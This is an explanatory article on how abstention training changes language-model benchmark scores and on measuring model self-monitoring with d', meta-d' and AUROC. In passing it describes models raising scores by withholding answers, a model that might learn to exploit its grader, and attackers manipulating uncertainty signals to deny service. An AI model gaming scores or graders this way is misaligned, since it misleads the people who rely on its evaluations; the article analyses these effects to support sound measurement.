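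A model presumably withholds the answers it is least likely to get right, so the top of the range may be unrealistic. If the withheld answers are right no more often than the given ones, full-coverage accuracy can't exceed *s*, but this only lowers the upper limits to 99% and 90%. The assumption can also fail. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty signals to deny service while its accuracy stays high, so an abstention doesn't prove that the model was unsure.

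When models were forced to answer questions they had declined, they got few right in one study and nearly all right in another. With the full prompt that Zong and colleagues tested, GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of PopQA questions and got 64.5% of those right. Its accuracy on the full set could therefore have been anywhere from 36% to 80%, depending on the answers it withheld. With its best guesses included, it got 45% right, so only about one in five of the withheld answers was correct. Che and colleagues trained a small model until it almost never answered, but when they forced it to answer, it was right at least 94% of the time.

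Suppose a model used to answer every question, with accuracy *a*, and now answers a fraction *c* of them, with selective accuracy *s*. It gives more right answers than before only if *cs* exceeds *a*, so *s* must exceed *a*/*c* to prove that the model has improved. If it started with 60 right answers out of 100 and now answers 70 questions, the limit is 85.7%, the same one that Rabanser and Papernot derive for a perfect ranking of unchanged answers. Withholding alone could explain a rise up to that limit, but above it at least some answers must have changed. If the model now answers fewer than 60 questions, selective accuracy can't prove an improvement, because even perfect answers would fall short of the original 60.

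The test is harder to pass when the older model also abstained, because it might have answered some of the skipped questions correctly. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and abstained on 1%, so it could have reached 25% at most. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and abstained on 52%. If it had answered every question, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 22% to 74%, or from slightly below o4-mini's to about three times as high.

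### What a score counts an abstention as

Any single score over all questions has to give an abstention some value, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual scores do this implicitly. Accuracy over all questions counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while the share of all questions answered wrongly counts it as a right one, because neither adds to the errors. Subtracting that share from accuracy puts an abstention midway between a right answer and a wrong one.

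A model can therefore change its score just by abstaining more. Here are two imaginary models, each of which first answers all 100 questions and then withholds half of its answers at random:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong | Wrong, of all not correct | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 60% |
| Stronger, withholds half | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 29% | 60% |
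| Weaker, answers everything | 30 | 70 | 0 | −40 | 100% | 30% |
| Weaker, withholds half | 15 | 35 | 50 | −20 | 41% | 30% |

If a model tosses a coin to decide whether to answer each question, it halves its number of wrong answers without getting any better at choosing which questions to answer. The coin also improves the weaker model's total of right answers minus wrong answers from −40 to −20, because that model is wrong more often than right. Random abstention doesn't raise selective accuracy, but that measure also doesn't account for the model now answering only half the questions.

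AA-Omniscience defines hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct. This rate can improve when a model withholds right answers and worsen when it learns new facts. A model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions has a rate of 50% (20 of 40). If it withholds ten of its right answers, the rate improves to 40% (20 of 50). If it instead learns ten of the facts it was abstaining on, the rate worsens to 67% (20 of 30).

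### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, created AA-Omniscience, the test on which Reflection AI reported Beam's score. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An agent built on GPT-5 wrote questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous, too easy or dependent on the wording of one source.

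The model has to answer from memory, without documents or tools. In the prompt, the model is told to give just the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong. A second language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question requires the heating value of a kind of coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, and a reply of "25" is partially correct.

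If a model says it doesn't know, its response counts as not attempted, even if it also names the right answer. In an example from the grading instructions, a model says it doesn't know who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the response gets no credit. Accuracy on this test therefore understates what a model that hedges can produce.

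The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Partial answers and abstentions count as zero. As with TruthRL's reward, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. But the prompt doesn't include the scoring rule, so two models that know the same facts could get different net scores because their developers trained one to be more cautious than the other.

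When the test was new, this scoring strongly favored abstention. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got 39% of the questions right and Claude 4.5 Haiku only 16%, yet Haiku had the higher net score. Their hallucination rates, 81% and 26% respectively, imply that GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and Haiku about 22%, which gives net scores of roughly −10 and −6. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for an error, which would lower the break-even chance of being right from 50% to 33%.

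Version 1.1 appeared in October 2026 and keeps the one-point penalty. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected others, added new ones and changed the grading model. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across the two versions. In its overall index of model intelligence, accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%, which a model would get in full by refusing every question.

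### The standings in December 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning effort, first on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The net score is accuracy minus the share of questions answered wrong, so the model got 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of its 21% non-correct responses that were wrong answers, is therefore 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the actual rate could be between 51% and 63%.

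Other models have the lowest hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, and Gemini 4 Argon are both at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, is at 8%. The written summary names only the top three models on each measure, so Carbon's accuracy has to be inferred. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes Carbon's rate as the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, so its accuracy is at least 45%. Its accuracy is also no higher than about 65%, because above that, a model with a 4.2% hallucination rate would exceed the third-best net score on the leaderboard, 64.

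The same reasoning can't give an exact figure for LFM3. An earlier and larger model in the family, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, got 8.7% of the original questions right, so the table below assumes 8% for LFM3, only as an illustration.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score | Possible full-coverage accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 | 79% to 88% |
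| Gemini 4 Carbon, at its floor | 45% | 2.3% | 52.7% | 4.2% | 43 | 45% to 98% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, at its ceiling | 65% | 1.5% | 33.5% | 4.2% | 64 | 65% to 99% |
| LFM3-1.7B, if 8% right | 8% | 7.4% | 84.6% | 8% | 1 | 8% to 93% |

The accuracy column is the most informative about knowledge because it is the only one that a model can't improve by withholding answers. It is a lower bound on the share of answers a model can produce from memory, which is 79% for Fable 5.2. If Carbon had to guess, it might produce more than 79% or far less, so the standings don't show which model knows more.

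The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Fable's rate is 57%, but it got only 12% of all questions wrong, or about 13% of those it answered if the "neither" column, which also includes partial answers, is counted entirely as abstentions. A model can also have a low rate while knowing little. If LFM3 gets 8% right, its rate is almost as low as Carbon's, but it gives at most a fifth as many right answers, and only about half of the answers it gives are correct. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters.

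Model size gives another reason to interpret the two columns differently. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with public weights, larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. We would expect this if accuracy mostly reflects how much knowledge a model has stored and the hallucination rate mostly reflects how its developer trained it to behave.

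Reasoning effort may also affect the hallucination rate. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Argon on a factual test, but the December standings gave Carbon a slightly lower rate. The launch results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) were for Carbon at high effort, while the December figure is for medium effort. If this difference explains the reversal, Carbon became less cautious when it reasoned for longer, as Beam did.

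The accuracies in the table imply only about 45 to 70 wrong answers on 3,000 questions, so a few dozen grading mistakes could also change Carbon's rate a great deal.

### Three upgrades

In March 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a net score of 33, compared with 16 for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy fell slightly, from 56% to 55%. The net score doubled because wrong answers fell from about 40% of all questions to about 22%.

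If the newer model had the same answers as Gemini 3 Pro and only withheld more of them, about 18 of every 19 extra answers it withheld were wrong. That selectivity would be an achievement, because random withholding would have removed more right answers than wrong ones. Either the newer model was very good at selecting which answers to withhold, or it also produced some new right answers that made up for others it withheld. The published scores fit both explanations, and neither requires it to have more knowledge than Gemini 3 Pro.

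Interfaze's model page *LFM2.5 8B A1B* shows an even sharper change between that small model and its predecessor, LFM2-8B-A1B. The net score rose from −78.4 to −24.7, while accuracy rose only from 7.3% to 8.7%. The published rates imply that wrong answers fell from 86% of all questions to 33%, which accounts for 52 of the 54 points gained. Selective accuracy rose from about 8% to 21%, and a reader who saw only that increase might think the new model knew more than twice as much. The developer had also added reasoning, more pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of abstention.

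The evidence for a gain in capability is stronger for Claude Fable. On the original questions, Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, so it got about 24% wrong. Even if it had correctly answered every question it skipped, its accuracy would have been only about 76%. Fable 5.2 reached 79%, which would prove that it could answer more questions correctly if both models had been given the same ones, but it was tested on version 1.1. Most models score lower on that version because the easy questions were removed, so the change in difficulty probably doesn't explain the rise. Corrected questions and a new grader could have contributed.

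### Controls that support a stronger claim

A developer who wants to show that abstention training improved more than the threshold needs further measurements:

- The model should answer every question before and after training, with the same instructions to guess. The wording matters, since a change of prompt moved GPT-5 mini's forced accuracy by six points in the experiments by Zong and colleagues.
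- A comparison with a filter on the original model should be at matched coverage.
- Both versions should face the same questions, and the developer should track each one, because totals can hide answers that training corrected or broke.
- Someone should check a sample of the grading by hand, because a strict match can reject true answers, as Terven and colleagues found when they reviewed theirs. The grader used in testing should also differ from the one used in training. Zhang and colleagues used two different language models so that a model which had learned to exploit the first would not profit from it in the test.
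- The developer should publish the whole risk–coverage curve, which plots the share of wrong answers against the share of questions answered as the threshold moves.

The right-hand end of the curve, at 100% coverage, is the model's error rate when it must answer every question. The shape of the rest depends on how well the confidence score ranks the answers. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage, but this area depends on both accuracy and ranking. For example, if two models both rank their answers perfectly, the area is 9.4% for one that gets 60% of all questions right and 5.0% for one that gets 70% right. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training for accuracy reduced the area in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence score, and in many of those 28 the AUROC fell.

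The full curve is harder to draw for a model trained to abstain. Filtering out more of its answers traces the curve only below the model's own coverage, because a filter can't restore answers the model never gave. Forcing the model to answer the questions it declined gives the rest of the curve, at higher coverage.

With these measurements, a developer can distinguish the three improvements in the example of 100 questions. If forced accuracy rises by more than chance and changes in guessing could explain, the model is producing more right answers, through new facts or better recall. If only the errors at matched coverage fall, the model has become better at choosing which questions to answer. If neither changes, the developer has only moved the threshold for abstaining. A rise in selective accuracy alone is consistent with all three.

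### Where errors are expensive

Selective accuracy estimates how likely a model's answer is to be right, which many users care about more than capability. It is an average, so any particular answer may be more or less reliable. On AA-Omniscience, selective accuracy is about 87% for Fable 5.2 and between 95% and 98% for Carbon, if partial answers are excluded. The benchmark's questions are difficult, and the figures would be different on the questions a typical user asks.

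Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, Fable scores 67 per hundred questions and Carbon scores at most 64. If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points, Fable scores 79 − 12*L*. With an accuracy of 65%, Carbon scores 65 − 1.5*L* and overtakes Fable once *L* is above about 1.3. With an accuracy of 45%, it overtakes Fable once *L* is above about 3.5. Carbon is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a false answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, even on the least favourable assumption about how many questions it answers.

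A lawyer who files a case invented by a model may lose much more than the minute lost to an "I don't know." Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one, the court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

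The comparison uses both products as they come. It doesn't show that Carbon is better at recognising its errors, because a filter on Fable's answers might match or exceed Carbon's selective accuracy at the same coverage.

### When to search or ask someone

Abstention is also useful because it can trigger a web search, a database query, or a handoff to a stronger model or a person. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit this role, because a well-calibrated model can send the right queries to outside tools. A badly calibrated model makes unnecessary searches and answers from memory when it should search.

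Suppose that search finds the right answer to 80% of questions, whatever they are about. The model with 60 right answers out of 100 withholds its 30 least confident answers, of which 25 are wrong, and searches for those. It gets 55 right from memory and 24 from searching, or 79 in total. Searching for all 100 would give 80. Using the abstention signal therefore saves 70 searches and gives one fewer right answer.

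Most of that benefit comes from good discrimination. If the model searched for 30 questions picked at random, it would get 42 right from memory and 24 from searching, for a total of 66. If it ranked its answers better, so that 29 of the 30 it withheld were wrong, it would get 59 right from memory and 24 from searching. That total of 83 is more than it would get by searching for everything. Training that improves discrimination can therefore help an assistant answer more questions correctly even if it adds no facts to the model.

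Real searches are less helpful, partly because the facts a model has failed to learn are often obscure, and obscure facts tend to be harder to find. Search can also return irrelevant documents, which made an untrained model's answers much less accurate in experiments by Zhou and colleagues. A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues mention acronyms, which a model has to understand before it can look up the right thing.

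In the example, the assistant went from 60 right answers to 79 by gaining access to knowledge through search. That access is worth having, and a user would reasonably say the assistant had become more knowledgeable, but the model's weights are unchanged and it has not stored any of that knowledge. When the assistant searches, its answer depends on the documents that come back, and if the developer disconnects the search engine, it gets 60 right again.

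The FACTS benchmark suite (Google DeepMind, 2025) scores answers from memory separately from answers with search. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 35% on the memory questions and by 55% on the search questions. The first figure measures improvement in what the model can produce by itself. The second may also reflect better queries, better reading of the results and better decisions about when to search. A developer who wanted the model itself to know what it finds through search would have to train it on that information, and could then check the result by asking the same questions with search switched off.

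## Measuring self-monitoring apart from knowledge

A model that learns more facts may become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones just because the questions are now easier for it. When its AUROC rises, it may have become better at monitoring itself, or it may only know more. Psychologists have the same problem when they study people, and a few researchers have started to apply methods from psychology to language models.

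Psychologists call performance on a task "type 1" and judgements of one's own performance "type 2". Answering a quiz question is type 1, and saying how sure you are of the answer is type 2. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) separates three aspects of type 2 judgements. Bias is how confident someone is overall. Sensitivity, also called discrimination, is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Efficiency is their sensitivity relative to how well they do the task.

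### d', meta-d' and their ratio

Signal detection theory measures type 1 performance on tasks with two possible answers, using a number called d'. Suppose someone has to say whether the word "the" is missing from a sentence. They say "missing" for 84% of the sentences that lack the word and for 16% of those that don't. d' is the first percentage minus the second, after each is converted to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve (84% becomes +1, 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes −1), so here it is 2. Someone who says "missing" more readily, for 93% and 31% of the sentences, also has a d' of 2, so the measure doesn't depend on which answer a person favours.

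If half of the sentences lack the word, the first person gets about 841 of 1,000 right. Suppose they also mark each answer as "sure" or "unsure". An ideal judge bases confidence on all the evidence behind each answer. If an ideal judge marked 500 of the 841 right answers as "sure", they would also mark about 23 of the 159 wrong ones as "sure". This person marks 500 of the right answers (59%) and 42 of the wrong ones (26%) as "sure". An ideal judge with a d' of only 1.4 could produce those percentages, so 1.4 is the person's meta-d', the d' an ideal judge would need to produce the same confidence ratings. The ratio of meta-d' to d' is 0.7. Fleming and Lau would call this 70% efficiency, meaning that 30% of the evidence behind the answers was lost when the person judged them.

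A simpler measure, type 2 d', applies the formula for d' directly to the 59% and the 26%, which gives 0.87. But this measure changes with bias. With the same evidence, the ideal judge in the example has a type 2 d' of 1.12 when it is sure of 76% of its answers and 1.50 when it is sure of only 16%. AUROC avoids this problem because it covers every threshold.

### Why ability limits self-judgement

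Someone who guesses at random has no evidence for telling their right answers from their wrong ones. More generally, people normally have only the evidence that produced an answer to judge it by, so meta-d' should not exceed d'.

This limit can fail when more evidence arrives after the answer. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, simulated a chooser who was right 69% of the time and a judge who received a further clue. The ratio of meta-d' to d' was 1.7 when the clue was weak and 4.5 when it was strong. People seem to gain such evidence just by waiting. The recordings in *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* indicate that the brain keeps accumulating evidence after a choice, even without further sensory input. A language model would be in a similar position if it answered immediately and then reasoned, drew more samples or searched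 the web before stating its confidence.

*Blind Insight* reports a result that is harder to explain. Thirty-three people who had done no better than chance on a task still gave confidence ratings that slightly separated their right answers from their wrong ones. This suggests that the limit may have exceptions, but the sample is too small to justify abandoning it.

Because self-judgement depends on ability, AUROC can mislead when ability differs. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks with two possible answers: spotting a missing "the", telling positive from negative sentences, and telling spoken from written ones. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC closely followed d', with a rank correlation of 0.9. The ratio of meta-d' to d' ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90,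 so every model used only part of its evidence when judging its answers. DeepSeek on positive and negative sentences had a higher AUROC than Mistral on spoken and written ones but a lower ratio, so its confidence was a better guide to its answers although it used a smaller share of its evidence.

### An information measure for open-ended questions

In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tried to separate knowledge from self-monitoring on open-ended questions, and had to correct the work twice. Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is), giving 224,000 answers. Each answer's confidence score was the average log-probability of its tokens.

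The first version, in March 2026, used the ratio of meta-d' to d'. But a question like "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" doesn't offer two options, so it has no ordinary d'. One can only treat "right" and "wrong" as the two categories, with the confidence score as the response. Meta-d' comes from the same table of confidence and correctness, so this procedure forces the ratio close to 1. Cacioli concluded that the remaining differences between models reflected the shapes of their confidence distributions, not how well they monitored themselves.

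The replacement, which Dayan had proposed for people, is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence score removes. The imaginary model has 60 right answers out of 100 and three levels of confidence. Before we see its confidence, our uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.97 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Given the level, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits for the top level (27 of 30 right), 0.88 for the middle one (28 of 40) and 0.65 for the bottom one (5 of 30). The average over all 100 answers is 0.69 bits, so the confidence score removes 0.28 bits, or 29% of the original uncertainty.

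The latest version, in July 2026, also corrected the marking. The automatic scorer had often rejected a right answer when it came inside a longer sentence, which penalized wordy models. It had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, judged against human marking. The corrected scorer raised every model's accuracy, by between 2.7 and 13.3 points. These are the revised results at a temperature of 1:

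| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Uncertainty removed, TriviaQA | Uncertainty removed, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 30.0% | 14.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.0% | 0.792 | 20.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 58.4% | 0.833 | 26.3% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 0.760 | 15.1% | 10.8% |

Under the old marking, ranking the models by how informative their confidence was gave the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy. The correction removed this result. Mistral had ranked first on informativeness and is now third on TriviaQA. The rank correlation between informativeness and accuracy is now −0.80 on TriviaQA, which means little with four models, and zero on Natural Questions. Cacioli still describes Gemma's confidence as the least informative on both sets, but Mistral scores lower in the table on Natural Questions.

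The informativeness of confidence still varies almost twofold on TriviaQA and is still lowest on science and technology for all four models. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered accuracy but barely changed how informative confidence was for three of the four, so a model's accuracy can change while its self-monitoring stays about the same.

Models with more informative confidence also gained more from abstaining. When each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, accuracy rose by 26.3 points for the Llama base model and 17.4 for Gemma. Ranking the four models by gain gave the same order as ranking them by informativeness, although this would happen by chance one time in 24. The match is also largely expected, because both measures depend on how well the same confidence score ranks the same answers.

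The new measure doesn't fully remove the effect of ability. In Dayan's simulation, an ideal judge with no further clue would remove only 0.052 of 0.89 bits, or 6%, so a low figure can come from a hard task as well as from poor self-monitoring. The corrected scorer also still makes mistakes. Of the answers it rejects, 18.4% are right, and this share differs between models by a factor of 2.4.

### Training a model to report what it knows

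In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tried to improve type 2 sensitivity directly. They asked a model each TriviaQA question in one conversation and, in a separate one, asked whether it knew the answer, yes or no. The model therefore judged itself without seeing its answer.

Park and colleagues' training method, ESMA, adds random noise to the model's weights to make many variants, tests each variant on both kinds of question, and moves the weights towards the variants that score best. A correct answer earns 1 point, and so does a self-report that matches whether the answer was correct, so the model gains nothing by deliberately failing and admitting ignorance instead of answering correctly. When they rewarded only the self-report, the model learned to say "I don't know" to every question. With slower training, its accuracy still fell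 from 42.9% to 35.7%.

The table also includes models that they trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used for Beam.

| Model | Training | Type 2 d' | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | ESMA | 0.20 → 0.93 | 42.9% → 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GRPO | 0.20 → 0.70 | 42.9% → 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | ESMA | 0.29 → 1.02 | 35.7% → 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GRPO | 0.29 → 0.87 | 35.7% → 35.0% |
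| Qwen2.5 7B | ESMA | 0.64 → 0.94 | 50.4% → 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | ESMA | 0.04 → 0.92 | 46.5% → 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ESMA | 0.20 → 0.89 | 53.7% → 55.6% |

With ESMA, accuracy stayed about the same only for the smallest model. The other models also became more accurate, so their results mix gains in self-monitoring with gains in accuracy. With GRPO, type 2 d' rose a great deal at both model sizes while accuracy hardly changed.

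A change in bias can't explain much of this. The smallest model output "yes" less often after ESMA (38%, down from 54%), which could raise type 2 d' a little. But the 3B model's "yes" rate rose from 18% to 51%, which should lower d'. AUROC also rose for the three Qwen2.5 models in the table, to about 0.75 from a range of 0.60 to 0.68.

If type 2 sensitivity rises while accuracy stays the same, added facts probably didn't cause the rise, and a new abstention threshold can't explain the higher AUROC. The model has become better at distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't, as in improvement (b) of the 100-question example. This is evidence against the claim that abstention training can only move a threshold, but not against the weaker claim that the model learns no new facts. It also doesn't support the view that learning to abstain improves the answers.

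The skill also carried over to abstaining. When the prompt invited the 3B model to say "I don't know", a format ESMA had never used, the model chose appropriately between answering and abstaining 78.1% of the time, up from 59.9%. It still withheld some answers it could have given. With the invitation, 40.9% of its responses were right, compared with 51.2% without it.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the model was just saying "yes" when a question contained familiar terms. They first taught the 1.5B model facts about invented events from the FictionalQA question set, and then applied ESMA using only TriviaQA. Type 2 d' on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while accuracy went from 51.6% to 51.1%. Feedback on TriviaQA answers could not have shown the model which invented facts it had retained. However, the model had trained on only half of the FictionalQA questions, and if the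 test included both halves, it could have done well by recognising the questions it had seen. It would still have been using information about its own past, but more crudely than by checking whether it could recall a particular answer.

These results don't establish whether training created the signal or gave the model a way to report it. Adding only the largest 10% of the weight changes to the original 1.5B model raised its type 2 d' from 0.20 to 0.75, about three quarters of the full gain. Park and colleagues suggest that a specialised part of the network may be responsible, though 10% of the weights is about 150 million numbers. They did not compare the trained self-reports with agreement among the untrained model's samples. In Cacioli's results, plain token probabilities from untrained models had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, at least as high as ESMA's 0.75. Those models were mostly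 larger, and their scores came from finished answers, which makes the task easier. But the comparison is still a reason not to treat a model's poor self-reports before training as the limit of what its outputs could reveal.

### Confidence scales and weight precision

These measures can also change when the model's knowledge has not. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked models to state their confidence on different numerical scales. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, six models gave one of just three values in 78% to 92% of their reports. The ratio of meta-d' to d' was higher on a scale of 0 to 20, rising from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick and from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2. On a scale of 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's ratio fell to 0.69. Dai and Wang calculate d' from confidence and correctness, the procedure Cacioli abandoned, so the size of these effects is doubtful. Still, a researcher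 who changes the scale between two tests could mistake its effect for a change in the model.

The precision of a model's weights can also affect the ratio of meta-d' to d'. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, which is called quantisation. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on the same 3,000 questions with weights stored at about 5 bits and at 16 bits. By the ratio, arts and literature went from the worst of four subjects (0.61) to the best (1.54), and the two rankings were uncorrelated. By AUROC, the subjects ranked in the same order at both precisions. Because the questions were open-ended, the result is better evidence against using the ratio for such questions than evidence that quantisation rearranges a model's self-knowledge. The values of d' were also all below 0.9, and dividing by a small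 number makes a ratio unstable.

### Measures that suit open-ended questions

For open-ended questions, AUROC is the best default, provided that full-coverage accuracy is reported beside it. It needs no second option and doesn't depend on where a model sets its threshold. The information measure is a reasonable addition, but it ranked Cacioli's four models exactly as AUROC did. It would also give a perfect score to a model that was always sure when wrong and unsure when right, so using it also requires checking that accuracy rises with confidence.

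Type 2 d' is useful when a model gives only a yes or a no, but it becomes unreliable when nearly all the reports are the same. Park and colleagues found that R-Tuning lowered it from 0.44 to −0.24 in a small base model. Their other figures imply that the trained model said "yes" to fewer than 1% of the questions, so the −0.24 depends on very few "yes" answers and is weak evidence of a serious loss of self-knowledge.

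The ratio of meta-d' to d' suits two-choice tasks. A researcher could turn facts into true-or-false statements to use it, but recognising a true statement is easier than recalling a name.

No formula fully removes the effect of knowledge from these measures, so it is safest to hold the answers fixed. Terven and colleagues did this when they tested a learned selector on a frozen model's answers. If training has changed the model's weights, one could compare its confidence scores from before and after training, using only the questions where its answer stayed the same. Any rise in AUROC on those questions could not come from better answers.
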